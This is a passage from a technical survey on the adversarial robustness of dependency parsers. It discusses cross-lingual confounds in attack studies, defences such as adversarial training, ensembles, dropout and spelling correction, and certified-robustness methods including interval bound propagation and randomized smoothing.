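Case endings might make a parser more or less robust. A parser for a language with many cases can recognise an object by its ending even when the stem is unfamiliar, which should help against substitutions that keep the ending. But a misspelling can destroy the ending. In Polish, *kobieta* (woman, as subject) and *kobietę* (woman, as object) differ by one letter. Averages over 14 languages could hide both effects.

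Languages also differ in how much meaning a single word carries. The Finnish word *talossani* means "in my house", so replacing one word in Finnish can change as much as replacing three in English. At least by this measure, a budget of one word in ten allows more change in Finnish than in English.

A rule that the new word must have the same tag as the original is stricter in some treebanks than in others. Among the 14 treebanks, the Polish one has 623 language-specific tags and the Finnish one has 14. The Polish tags are fine enough to distinguish case, number and gender, while 14 tags can't cover much beyond the basic word classes. The same rule would therefore give an attacker much more freedom in Finnish.

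The effect of word order can depend on the parser's design. In some sentences, arcs cross when drawn above the words. *Investigating Multilingual Approaches for Parsing Universal Dependencies* (Barry, 2022) gives the example "A hearing is scheduled on the issue today", where "on the issue" belongs to "hearing" and "today" to "scheduled". Such sentences are rare in English and more common in German. CRF2O, one of the six parsers that Chen and colleagues tested, can't produce crossing arcs. It scored below 80% on German, but above 90% when the evaluation skipped the sentences with crossing arcs, roughly 3,000 of 23,000. The results of attacking CRF2O in both languages would therefore partly reflect this limitation.

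Treebank size may matter more than any property of the language. In the misspelling study, the Lithuanian treebank has 153 training sentences, the Spanish one 14,305 and the Turkish one 14,851. Even in unedited text, most words will be new to a parser trained on 153 sentences. If misspellings then reduced the Lithuanian parser's accuracy more than the Spanish parser's, the cause could be Lithuanian grammar or the lack of training data.

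Small treebanks also tend to have weaker tools. Alonso-Alonso and colleagues compared parsers given correct POS tags with parsers given predicted ones. Correct tags raised the biaffine parser's average LAS by 2.8 points on a group of mostly large treebanks and by 9.0 points on a group with little data. A few languages had results only with correct tags, so the two averages for a group may not cover the same treebanks. A weak tagger also weakens the filter meant to exclude invalid edits.

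The language model that suggests replacement words can also be weaker. For Irish, Barry trained a new model, gaBERT, and compared it with multilingual models on 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, the same task BERT performs in an attack. His categories for the answers included copies and gibberish. If half of a model's suggestions are unusable, the attack has fewer ways to succeed, and the parser looks robust because the language model is weak.

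Treebanks also differ in how annotators applied the shared guidelines and in sentence length, which affects any success rate that counts whole sentences. Such differences can be misleading. As Alonso-Alonso and colleagues recount, Søgaard concluded in 2020 that some treebanks are easier to parse partly because more of their test trees have the same shape as trees in the training data. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls in 2021 and found that treebank size and sentence length explained much of the effect.

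### How the choice of treebanks changes the answer

Most researchers lack the resources to test every UD treebank, so they pick a sample. Alonso-Alonso and colleagues ran the same three types of parser on several samples that earlier papers had used. On a popular set of mostly Indo-European treebanks, the transition-based and biaffine parsers looked nearly equal, with the transition-based parser ahead by 0.03 points of LAS. But it was 0.88 points behind on a more varied set, and 1.96 points behind on treebanks with very little data.

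They also took the published scores of 26 parsers on 82 treebanks and drew a million random sets of ten treebanks. The results varied substantially from set to set. These were ordinary accuracy scores, but a ranking by robustness should be at least as unstable, because each robustness figure depends on two scores and on the attack.

The misspelling study's 14 treebanks are more varied than many samples, but Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares don't claim that they represent human languages in general. Four of the languages are Germanic, and none is Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. The study covers only languages written in Latin script, partly because the team had no access to proficient speakers of languages written in other alphabets.

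### A fair comparison

A fair test would start with the same content in every language. UD includes parallel treebanks of the same 1,000 sentences translated into many languages. Using them would remove most differences in topic and reduce differences in length, although translated sentences can keep some of the original's structure.

Researchers should also train the parsers on equal amounts of data. For Spanish, they could train separate parsers on all 14,305 sentences, on 1,300 and on 153. If the one trained on 153 sentences were as fragile as the Lithuanian parser, training size would be the likely cause. If the Lithuanian parser were still more fragile, researchers could look more closely at the language, the annotation or the tools. Three sizes and three random seeds would require nine training runs per language, or at most 126 for 14 languages. The actual total would be lower because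 several treebanks are too small for the larger sizes.

Candidate words are the hardest part to equalise across languages. Kalpakchi and Boye's number swaps nearly do this, since the same 50 candidates work in every language that writes years in digits and no language model has to suggest them. Limiting the test to years would also avoid the problem with Russian nouns. For ordinary words, native speakers would have to check samples of the edits, and researchers would have to report how many valid candidates each word had. If one language has ten valid candidates per word and another has three, the attack could draw three at random in both.

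The attack should count an agreement change, such as "der" to "die", as part of the swap that requires it. Otherwise, a budget of one edit would exclude most German noun swaps that change gender. Reporting the numbers of both swaps and changed words would show how much this rule matters.

Each language would then need both the average loss from a random edit and the loss from the worst edit found, measured on the same candidate edits. Number swaps show why both are useful. Swedish had about four times as many harmful swaps as Russian, but six times as many sentences with at least one harmful swap.

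## Retraining and combining parsers as defences

The most common defence against word edits is adversarial training. Researchers attack the parser's training sentences, add the edited versions to the training data, and retrain the parser. Zheng et al., Han et al. and Wang et al. tried this method. Other defences average the predictions of several parsers, hide part of the input during training, or repair the text before parsing it.

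### Adversarial training step by step

Retraining starts with a parser trained on a treebank. An attack searches the training sentences for harmful edits, just as it would search test sentences. Each edited sentence then needs a tree, because the parser can't learn from a sentence without one. Researchers then train a new parser on the original and edited sentences together.

The three groups used very different amounts of edited text. The PTB has about 40,000 training sentences. Han and colleagues added 2,000 edited sentences, Zheng and colleagues attacked half of the training set, and Wang and colleagues attacked all of it.

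The studies also chose trees for the edited sentences differently. In the two substitution studies, each edited sentence keeps the gold tree of the original. Han and colleagues couldn't do this, because their generator can add and remove words. They parsed each new sentence with their two reference parsers and kept it only if both returned the same tree.

### How wrong trees enter the training data

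Suppose an attack changes "Casey ate pizza with cutlery" to "Casey ate pizza with pineapple". The original gold tree attaches "with" to "ate", so pairing it with the edited sentence in the new training data treats pineapple as a utensil. A parser trained on enough examples like this learns to ignore the noun when it attaches the prepositional phrase.

Annotators judged that the edits had changed the structure of 15% of Wang and colleagues' edited test sentences and 20% to 25% of Zheng and colleagues'. If the rates are similar for training sentences, about a fifth of the trees added to the training data contain at least one wrong arc. Most arcs in those trees are still right, which may be why accuracy on unedited text barely falls.

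Wrong trees can also make the defence look better than it is. Both groups score attacked test sentences against the old gold trees, so a parser that has learned to attach "with pineapple" to "ate" is marked correct. Researchers could check for this with pairs of real sentences in which one word changes the attachment and annotators have drawn both trees. If retraining lowered accuracy on such pairs, it would have made the parser less sensitive to words that change the attachment.

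Agreement between reference parsers leads to a different kind of error. Han and colleagues kept only sentences on which the references agreed with each other and disagreed with the victim. Suppose the victim is wrong and both references are right on 80 generated sentences, and the victim is right and the references make the same mistake on another 20. The rule keeps all 100, so one in five trains the victim to make an error it didn't make before.

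### Attacking the parser again

Many adversarial sentences fail against a parser trained with a new random seed, so a retrained parser can do well on old adversarial sentences without being any harder to attack. Testing a defence therefore requires a new search against the defended parser, with the same budget and candidates. If the defence includes a spelling corrector or extra parsers, the search has to run against the whole system.

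*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) trained text classifiers with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% adversarial examples and attacked each one. Attack success fell by more than 10% for a classifier built on BERT and by 5% for a smaller network, so most attacks still worked.

None of the three parser studies says outright that it searched again after retraining. For two of them, the published numbers give some clues.

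### Resistance to one search but not another

Zheng and colleagues trained one set of parsers on examples from their black-box attack and another on examples from their white-box attack, then tested each against both attacks. The table shows UAS at the 15% budget.

| Parser and test | No defence | Trained on black-box examples | Trained on white-box examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, unedited text | 95.52 | 95.59 | 95.16 |
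| Words, black-box attack | 88.69 | 90.03 | 89.98 |
| Words, white-box attack | 80.35 | 80.82 | 88.87 |
| Characters, unedited text | 95.73 | 95.55 | 95.34 |
| Characters, black-box attack | 85.89 | 92.93 | 89.89 |
| Characters, white-box attack | 83.25 | 84.10 | 86.56 |

For the word-based parser, training on white-box examples raised UAS under the white-box attack by 8.5 points, while training on black-box examples raised it by less than half a point. The two attacks differ mainly in how they search, and the black-box search is weaker. The parser trained on black-box examples had learned to handle some of the edits that this search finds, but many other harmful edits remained. A defence tested only against the attack that produced its training data can therefore look much stronger than it is.

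Training on white-box examples protected the word-based parser against the black-box attack almost as well as training on black-box examples did. This suggests training on the strongest attack available, but the character-based parser scored three points higher against the black-box attack after training on black-box examples than after training on white-box ones. Training on a mixture of both might work better, though the paper reports no such test.

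The small gain of 0.47 points in UAS also suggests that Zheng and colleagues searched for new adversarial sentences against the retrained parsers. If they had reused white-box sentences found against the original parser, retraining alone should have made many of them fail as attacks and raised UAS by more. They refer to "test-time" attacks on the retrained parsers, which is consistent with a new search but doesn't confirm it.

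Training on white-box examples could also have made the gradients a worse guide for the attacker without removing the harmful edits. In that case, the black-box attack, which doesn't use gradients, might do more damage than the white-box one. It does less damage to every version of the parser, so there is no sign of this problem. However, the black-box search is weak, and a beam search would be a better check.

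### Attacking the whole training set

Zheng and colleagues limited themselves to half of the training data because earlier studies had found that too many adversarial examples lower accuracy on clean text. Wang and colleagues tested this limit by retraining each parser with 10% to 100% of the examples from their own attack. For most parsers, robustness stopped improving between 50% and 70%.

Retraining with all the examples barely changed LAS on unedited text, with differences between −0.19 and +0.04 points across eight parsers. For the biaffine parser with RoBERTa vectors, LAS fell from 95.41 to 95.30, while the attack's success rate fell from 46.1% to 29.5%.

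Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the higher quality of their examples. But theirs is a black-box attack, and retraining on the black-box examples of Zheng and colleagues also lowered UAS only slightly, by at most 0.18 points. Retraining on the white-box examples lowered it more, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Retraining on all of the older black-box examples would show whether quality makes the difference.

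Retraining also made the attacks that still succeeded less damaging. The attack lowered the RoBERTa parser's LAS by 5.99 points before retraining and by 2.28 after. Dividing these losses by the attack's success rate gives a rough loss per successfully attacked sentence, which fell from 13 points to about 8. In a 20-word sentence, that is a drop from two or three new errors to one or two.

Adversarial training helped the parser with ELECTRA vectors most, cutting its loss under attack by 65%, from 7.59 points to 2.65. This supports the idea that ELECTRA's vectors mark replaced words in a way that was absent from the parser's original training, since adversarial training supplies those vectors.

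The size of the real improvement depends on whether the attack searched for new edits after the parser was retrained. The table compares attack success rates after adversarial training with the success rates of old adversarial sentences on a parser that differs from the original only in its random seed.

| Parser and vectors | No defence | Old sentences, new seed | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
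| Biaffine, GloVe | 55.3% | 45.0% | 38.5% |
| Biaffine, ELMo | 47.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Biaffine, ELECTRA | 50.6% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Biaffine, RoBERTa | 46.1% | 39.8% | 29.5% |
| Stack-pointer, GloVe | 52.6% | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Stack-pointer, ELMo | 46.8% | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| Stack-pointer, ELECTRA | 50.3% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Stack-pointer, RoBERTa | 45.1% | 41.1% | 29.1% |

If the last column comes from a new search, adversarial training lowered attack success by 13 to 17 points for every parser. If it comes from the old sentences, a new seed alone would explain all but one or two points of the fall for ELECTRA, but the adversarial examples would still account for 10 to 12 points of the fall for the RoBERTa parsers.

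A new search seems more likely. Wang and colleagues attacked each new copy separately when they checked whether their results depended on the random seed, and their ensemble results, discussed below, also seem to come from new searches. Rerunning the published code on a retrained parser would confirm or rule this out.

### Two thousand sentences with agreed trees

Han and colleagues improved accuracy on ordinary text more than they improved robustness. After they added 2,000 generated sentences, the biaffine parser's UAS on unedited PTB text rose from 95.42 to 95.63, eliminating about one error in 20.

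Some of that gain could come from having more text, and the paper includes good controls for this. Adding 2,000 unedited news sentences on which the two references agreed raised UAS to 95.51. Using only sentences on which the references also disagreed with the victim gave 95.46. The generated sentences did better than either control when the comparison was repeated with five random seeds (p = 0.024 and p = 0.010). Neither substitution study reports a control with extra unedited text or random edits.

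Retraining improved robustness only slightly. Human annotators found an error in 72% of the adversarial sentences before retraining and 70% afterwards, a difference of one sentence in a sample of 50. The share of wrong words fell from 18.3% to 17.0%.

Han and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ for the fall in the sentence rate, but an ordinary one-tailed sign test gives 0.5 when two parsers' results on the same sentences differ by a net of one sentence. The reported test drew repeated random samples from the 50 sentences and probably treated those samples as independent evidence.

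The paper doesn't say whether the team retrained the generator to attack the new parser. If it didn't, the new parser failed on 70% of sentences from a generator trained to fool the old one, and a retrained generator might fool it more often. The small amount of training data could explain the weak result, since 2,000 sentences are only 5% of the PTB training set. Wang and colleagues, using a different attack, found that robustness kept improving well beyond 5%.

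### Averaging several parsers

An ensemble combines several parsers, in the hope that an edit that fools one won't fool the others. Wang and colleagues averaged the parsers' probabilities. If parser k gives word j a probability pₖ(j | i) of being the head of word i, then an ensemble of K parsers uses

p(j | i) = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(j | i),

and builds the tree from these averages.

An attacker can defeat an ensemble that averages its parsers' probabilities by making one parser very confident in a mistake. Suppose an edit makes one of four parsers give the correct head of a word a probability of only 0.2. If the other three give it 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.6 and the ensemble chooses correctly. But if the first parser gives the correct head 0.05 and the others give it 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65, the average is 0.475. If there is only one other candidate head, its average is 0.525, so the ensemble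 chooses it even though three of the four parsers favour the correct head.

The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues added biaffine parsers with other word vectors to the one with RoBERTa.

| Vectors in the ensemble | LAS, unedited text | LAS after attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.41 | 89.42 | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa, GloVe | 95.55 | 89.77 | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa, GloVe, ELMo | 95.58 | 89.97 | 42.5% |
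| All four, including ELECTRA | 95.63 | 90.12 | 41.5% |

Combining four parsers lowered the attack's success rate by 4.6 points, compared with 16.6 points for adversarial training of one parser. With the stack-pointer ensemble, the rate fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. Unlike adversarial training, the ensembles slightly raised accuracy on unedited text, which accounts for almost a third of the biaffine ensemble's gain in LAS under attack.

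Combining parsers permanently adds computation, because all four have to process every sentence and three of them contain a large pre-trained language model. Adversarial training requires a long attack on the training set, but the finished parser runs as fast as before. The two defences could be combined by averaging adversarially trained parsers, though Wang and colleagues report no results for this.

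Averaging copies of the same parser trained from different seeds also lowered almost all the success rates, with the largest effect for ELMo and the smallest for ELECTRA and RoBERTa. These ensembles probably faced a new search for adversarial sentences. Retraining with a new seed reduced the success of old adversarial sentences most for the biaffine parser with ELECTRA, so ELECTRA should have gained a lot if the ensembles had faced those old sentences. The four-vector ensemble probably faced a new search too, because it still failed on 41.5%, while sentences found against the RoBERTa parser fooled the other three biaffine parsers only 25.5% to 29.8% of the time.

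Wang and colleagues argue that ensembles should resist new attacks better than adversarial training does, because ensembles aren't tuned to one attack. This is plausible, but they tested only their own attack. A white-box attacker with access to all four parsers could calculate the gradient of the averaged output and look for edits that harm several parsers at once.

In *Error Diversity Matters*, a study of ordinary parsing, Shayegh, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined parsers that had learned without gold trees. They found that weak members can make an ensemble worse when their errors accumulate, so they chose members partly for the diversity of their errors. The same concern applies to an ensemble that gives equal weight to a RoBERTa parser and a less accurate GloVe parser.

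Kulkarni, Eulenstein and Li (2024), in *Empirical Analysis for Unsupervised Universal Dependency Parse Tree Aggregation*, compared equal and weighted voting among parsers on 71 UD treebanks. Their methods need only the finished trees, so they can combine parsers of any design. On low-resource languages, equal voting gave an average UAS of 81.7, below the 84.1 of the best single parser for each treebank. Their best method, which estimates each parser's reliability and discounts parsers that tend to agree with one another, reached 85.9. They didn't test any attack. Reliability estimated over a whole treebank might help little against an attacker who edits only a few sentences, because the fooled parser would keep the high weight based on its output for the other sentences.

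### Hiding words and letters during training

Word dropout is a training method that randomly replaces some words with the unknown-word symbol, so that a parser can't depend too heavily on any one word. Kasai and Frank found that it made a parser drastically better at handling sentences whose words it didn't know, so it should help when a substituted word is missing from the training data. It is less clear how well it works against a familiar but misleading word, because the parser still reads that word at test time.

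Character-level dropout hides some of the information a parser gets from a word's letters. The parser learns to rely more on the whole word and its neighbours, so a wrong letter should affect the parse less.

Training on actual misspellings can add to this protection. *CharacterBERT* (2020) used a test of reasoning about medical text to compare BERT with a version that builds each word from its characters. Their F1 scores differed by less than one point on clean text, but the character-based version led by about five points when 40% of the test words were misspelled. Both became more robust when the training text also contained misspellings, and the character-based version kept its lead.

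*Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (2021) retrained the Stanza parser on a mix of clean UD sentences and copies with wrongly inflected words. The retrained parser had a higher labelled attachment score (LAS) on text with such errors. Giving the edited copy the original sentence's tree is safer with inflection errors than with word substitutions, because a reader can usually tell which form the writer meant.

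Removing a type of input can also work. *Nightmare at test time* (2018) found that a parser trained without punctuation coped better with missing or extra punctuation than the same parser trained with heavy dropout. Stripping punctuation before parsing makes inserted commas useless to an attacker, but it also removes the commas that help show where a clause ends.

### Correcting the text before parsing

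A spelling corrector can run before any parser without retraining the parser. *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition* (2019) describes this arrangement for machine translation, where a separate model corrects misspelled words before the translation model processes the sentence.

*Modeling Input Uncertainty in Neural Network Dependency Parsing* (van der Goot and van Noord, 2018) showed that a corrector is still useful when the parser already reads characters. The experiments used non-standard text, and the corrector performed lexical normalization, which turns informal spellings into standard ones.

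Better correction brings only modest gains in parsing, however. In the competition described in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (2021), different systems normalized seven social-media treebanks, and parsers trained on formal text in four languages then processed them. The normalization systems differed much less in the resulting LAS than in the quality of their corrections, and a simple baseline did remarkably well. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) extends this kind of benchmark to Asian languages, which could help with tests on non-Latin scripts.

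The following table shows which edits each method could plausibly help with, judging by how it works.

| Edit | Character dropout | Word dropout | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "planned" → "plannd" | yes | partly | yes |
| "planned" → "panned" | little | little | only if it uses context |
| "freed" → "emancipated" | no | partly | no |
| "stock" → "exchange" | no | little | no |
| deleting "white" from "a white dress" | no | no | no |

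Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue that spelling and grammar checkers can detect most misspellings, insertions and deletions, because these usually make a sentence ungrammatical. Substituting a similar word is much harder to detect. For parsing, checkers are less effective against deletions than the paper suggests, since deleting "white" from "She wore a white dress" leaves a grammatical sentence.

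A spelling corrector can also introduce errors. If it changes "Casey fied a complaint" to "Casey fired a complaint" instead of "Casey filed a complaint", it turns a harmless misspelling into a word substitution. An attacker who targets the corrector and parser together could search for misspellings that the corrector repairs wrongly.

### Training against a changing attack

The parser studies generate their adversarial examples before retraining, so the examples become less relevant to the new parser's weaknesses as it learns. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in text classifiers by generating new adversarial examples at every training step.

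They do so without testing each substitute separately. If a word has T permitted substitutes (including itself) with vectors v₁ to v_T, the attack can use any mixture

v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

It adjusts the weights w to maximise the classifier's loss, and the training step then changes the classifier to reduce that loss. Most mixtures don't correspond to a real word, so a penalty pushes the weights towards a single substitute.

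On film reviews, one classifier's accuracy under a substitution attack rose from 1.0% to 79.0%. Training against shifts of limited size in any direction reached only 20.1%, probably because many of those shifts don't resemble real substitutions. The test attacks also differed from the one used in training. The same kind of check exposed the weakness of black-box training in parsers.

The same method could train a parser if the classifier's loss were replaced with the sum of the losses for each word's head and label. The main difficulty would be choosing substitutes that leave the gold tree unchanged, because training would otherwise concentrate on those that change it.

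No defence of syntactic parsers against adversarial word edits appears to have been published between 2024 and October 2026. Ezquerro and colleagues tested an "adversarial tagger" on parsing in 2025, but "adversarial" there refers to training against a second network that tries to distinguish the tagger's output from gold labels. This training raised average LAS from 87.49 to 87.70 on unedited text.

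Research on defending classifiers has continued, for example with *SemRoDe* (2024), which trains models to resist word-level attacks, but such defences don't always transfer to other tasks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) says that its defence doesn't directly apply to tasks with a separate prediction for each word, or to edits that change a sentence's length. A dependency parser makes a prediction for every word, so the defence would need to be modified to protect one even against simple substitutions.

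## Proving that no small edit can change the tree

When an attack fails, an untried edit might still have worked. A certificate is a proof that no edit from a stated set, within a stated budget, can change a given prediction.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right under every permitted edit. An attack can only overestimate it, because the search may miss a harmful edit, and a certificate can only underestimate it, because the proof may fail on a safe input. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) measured both estimates for film-review classifiers, allowing every word to change to a similar one. A network trained on extra reviews with random substitutions was still right on 35.2% of reviews after an attack, but the proof worked for only 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures. For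 a network trained to make the proof succeed more often, the attack gave 75.0% and the proof 74.2%.

### Trying every edit

The simplest way to get a certificate is to parse every sentence that the permitted edits can produce. Yang and colleagues point out that this is practical when the budget is fixed and small, because the number of edited sentences grows only as a power of sentence length. With three candidates per word and a budget of three edits, the earlier 20-word sentence takes seven seconds to check. A test set of 2,416 such sentences would take less than four and a half hours, so a certificate for the biaffine parser at this budget needs no new theory.

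Parsing every edited version soon becomes impractical as the budget grows. A budget of six edits in a 40-word sentence, with three candidates for each of 24 words, allows about 109 million versions, which would take 30 hours to parse. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions. Proofs at that scale have to cover many versions in one calculation.

### Carrying ranges through a network

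Interval bound propagation replaces every number inside a network with a range that contains its value under all permitted edits. It starts from the word vectors. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of word w, the range for that number runs from

lⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

taken over the original word and all its permitted substitutes. Together, these ranges form a box around the substitutes' vectors.

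Each layer then turns its input ranges into output ranges. A weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. For a product of two uncertain numbers, the extremes are among the four products of their end points. Jia and colleagues worked out such rules for recurrent networks and attention. The same rules should in principle apply to the biaffine parser, because it consists of a recurrent network and arc scores that multiply two uncertain vectors.

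The ranges are safe but often too wide. The invented embeddings used earlier were (4, 5) for "early", (4, 4) for "prompt", (2, 2) for "full" and (−3, 0) for "direct". Their box runs from −3 to 4 in the first number and from 0 to 5 in the second. If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, the four real words give −1, 0, 0 and −3, but the box gives a range from −8 to 4, because it includes corners such as (−3, 5) that belong to no word. Later layers can widen the range further. Jia and colleagues suggest that this widening is one reason their recurrent network reached a certified accuracy of only 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for a convolutional network, which combines short stretches of neighbouring words.

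The proof worked on 0.1% of reviews for an ordinarily trained convolutional network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to reduce both their ordinary loss and the upper bound on their worst-case loss. This made the proofs work, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%. If a biaffine parser lost eight points of UAS this way, it would score lower on unedited text than the undefended parser does under Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack.

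The boxes also allow every word to change at once. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that intervals can't directly express a cap on the number of edits. For a small budget, an evaluator could get around this by repeating the calculation for each choice of positions. A sentence with twelve replaceable words and a budget of three edits would need 220 calculations, each with boxes at three positions and exact vectors everywhere else. With 50 candidates per word, these would cover all 27.7 million sentences with up to three edits.

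### Voting over random substitutions

Randomized smoothing builds a new model from an existing one. The new model makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small edit to the input changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it can't change how often each answer appears by much.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a set of up to 100 similar words, and each copy draws a word from the set at every position. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the copies draw from the synonym's set instead, which has many of the same members. Let q be the share of a word's set that is certain to survive such a swap. If the attacker may change R words, no answer's share of the vote can move by more than

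Q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_R,

where q₁ to q_R are the R smallest overlaps in the sentence. The leading answer could lose Q and its closest rival could gain Q, so the leader is safe if it is ahead by more than 2Q. With overlaps of 0.9, one edit requires a lead of more than 20 percentage points, three edits require 54, and six require 94.

This method needs only the model's outputs, so a deep network doesn't loosen the bound. With BERT, Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews, even though the attacker could change every word. The guarantee applies to the voting model, not to BERT alone. It also has a chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample of copies. A 1% chance of error for each word of a 20-word sentence could add up to 20% for its tree, so a parser would need a smaller chance of error per word.

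Larger sets make the vote steadier but preserve less of the original text. With 20 words per set, a convolutional classifier was right on 88.47% of unedited reviews and had a certified accuracy of 65.58%. With 1,000 words per set, the figures were 67.54% and 65.13%. Larger sets would probably hurt a parser's accuracy more than a sentiment classifier's, since random substitutions can change the structure a parser is supposed to find.

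A parser should also vote on each word's head separately rather than on whole trees. If each of 20 arcs appeared in 95% of the copies independently, the complete tree would appear in only 36%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes the same problem for generated text, where votes on whole sequences are split among slight variations. Separate votes would keep the 95% shares, which could then serve as arc scores for choosing a tree.

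### A condition for the whole tree

A search of research papers up to October 2026 found no certificate computed for a syntactic parser. The nearest work, by La Malfa and colleagues, measures the damage from sampled edits but proves nothing about edits outside the sample. The following derivation is therefore an illustration of how a certificate could work for an arc-factored parser, whose tree score is the sum of its arc scores.

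Suppose that interval bounds or voting give a lower bound L(h, m) and an upper bound U(h, m) on the score of each arc, valid for every permitted substitution. Let h(m) be the head that the parser currently gives word m. The tree can't change if, for every word m and every other possible head j,

L(h(m), m) > U(j, m).

To see why, take any permitted edited sentence and compare the current tree with any rival tree, word by word. Where both trees give a word the same head, the two arc scores cancel. Where they differ, the current tree has the higher arc score. The rival differs for at least one word, so its total is lower. (Labels need a similar check on the classifier that chooses them.)

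In this example, an attacker may replace "sharply" in "Prices fell sharply" with "steeply" or "quickly". The table gives the range of each score over the three sentences. The scores are invented.

| Word | Current head | Score range | Strongest rival | Score range | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | fell | 7.5 to 9 | sharply | 2 to 4 | 3.5 |
| fell | root | 6 to 8 | Prices | 3 to 5 | 1 |
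| sharply | fell | 5 to 8 | Prices | 3 to 6 | −1 |

The proof works for "Prices" and "fell" but fails for the adverb, even though no attack exists. The adverb's current arc and its rival score 8 and 6 with "sharply", 6.5 and 4 with "steeply", and 5 and 3 with "quickly", so the current arc always leads by at least 2. The proof fails because it compares the current arc's lowest score, with "quickly", to the rival's highest score, with "sharply", and no sentence contains both adverbs. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly gives a range from 2 to 2.5, which completes the proof.

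The condition can also fail because it doesn't take into account that the arcs must form a tree. In the earlier "Casey hugged Kim" example, "Kim" scored 7 as the head of "hugged" and the root scored 6, so the condition fails even without an edit. A better check gives every current arc its lower bound and every other arc its upper bound, then runs the spanning tree algorithm once. If the current tree alone still has the highest score, no permitted edit can change it. If every score in that example could move by 0.5, the current tree would score 21.5 in this check, still higher than the 18.5 for the tree with "Kim" at the top.

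### How many arcs one edit can break

If an attacker can change the tree, a certificate may still guarantee that most of its arcs survive. Checking each arc separately and counting the safe ones makes this guarantee too weak, because the attacker must do all the damage with one edited sentence. Suppose a 20-word sentence has eight arcs that a one-word edit could change, but no single edit changes more than three. Counting safe arcs guarantees only 12, although at least 17 survive any one-word edit.

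*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) states the attacker's task in this form. For a parser, the number of arcs certain to survive is

min over x′ of Σₘ 1[word m keeps its head in x′],

where x′ ranges over the permitted sentences and the bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if not. Checking arcs separately amounts to taking a new minimum, and so a new edited sentence, for each word. For small budgets, an exhaustive search gives this number exactly, since the program can record how many arcs each edited sentence changes.

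In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) combine separate proofs into a stronger joint guarantee for models in which each prediction depends on only part of the input. Imagine a parser that handles the two halves of a 20-word sentence separately, and suppose the separate proofs show that each arc survives any one edit in its own half but don't cover two. With a budget of three edits, checking arcs one at a time guarantees nothing, because the attacker could spend two edits on any arc. But the attacker can't make two edits in each half with only three, so at least ten arcs must survive. Schuchardt and colleagues solve this kind of allocation problem with a linear program.

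Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify linked documents using nearby links. On one collection, it raised the average number of deleted document features that the certificate could tolerate from 7 to 351. Such gains are unlikely for parsers, because the biaffine parser's recurrent network processes the whole sentence before any arc is scored. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no advantage over separate certificates when every prediction depends on the entire input.

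### Insertions and deletions

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues extend smoothing to edits that change the length of a sequence. Their model deletes elements at random before each vote, and the resulting proof covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. If p is the chance of deleting each element and μ is the winning answer's share of the vote, the proof covers

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

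edits with the standard decision rule. They tested it on program files, to detect malicious software. After deleting 99.5% of the bytes in each copy, the model was still right on 96.5% of files, and its median proof covered 137 byte edits.

Sentences are too short for voting over copies with randomly hidden words to work well. Even with a unanimous vote, covering three edits requires hiding each word with a probability p of at least 0.79, which leaves about four words of a 20-word sentence. A word and its head would both remain in only about 4% of the copies, so most copies couldn't vote for the correct arc.

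Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid random deletion by limiting how fast a classifier's scores can change. If one edit can change the top answer's lead by at most G, a lead of g is safe for ⌊g/G⌋ edits, so a proof needs only one run of the model. On news articles, their best classifier was right on 74.80% of unedited texts. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Testing every possible single edit showed that about 62% of texts stayed correctly classified, so the proof covered a little under two-thirds of them.

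Each of these edits affects a single character. Changing "planned" to "panned" takes one edit, but changing "stock" to "exchange" takes eight, so the certificates cover some misspellings and hardly any word substitutions. Shorter texts were also harder to certify, which suggests that single sentences would be difficult. The method covers simple convolutional classifiers but not Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also mention a 2024 smoothing method by Zhang and others that covers inserting, deleting and reordering whole words.

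### What an unchanged tree is worth

A certificate covers only the edits on its list. If the list allows "sharply" to be replaced with "steeply" or "quickly", the proof doesn't show whether replacing it with "badly" would change the tree. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification methods, cites an experiment in which language models trained with interval bounds were still not robust to changes in syntax and meaning.

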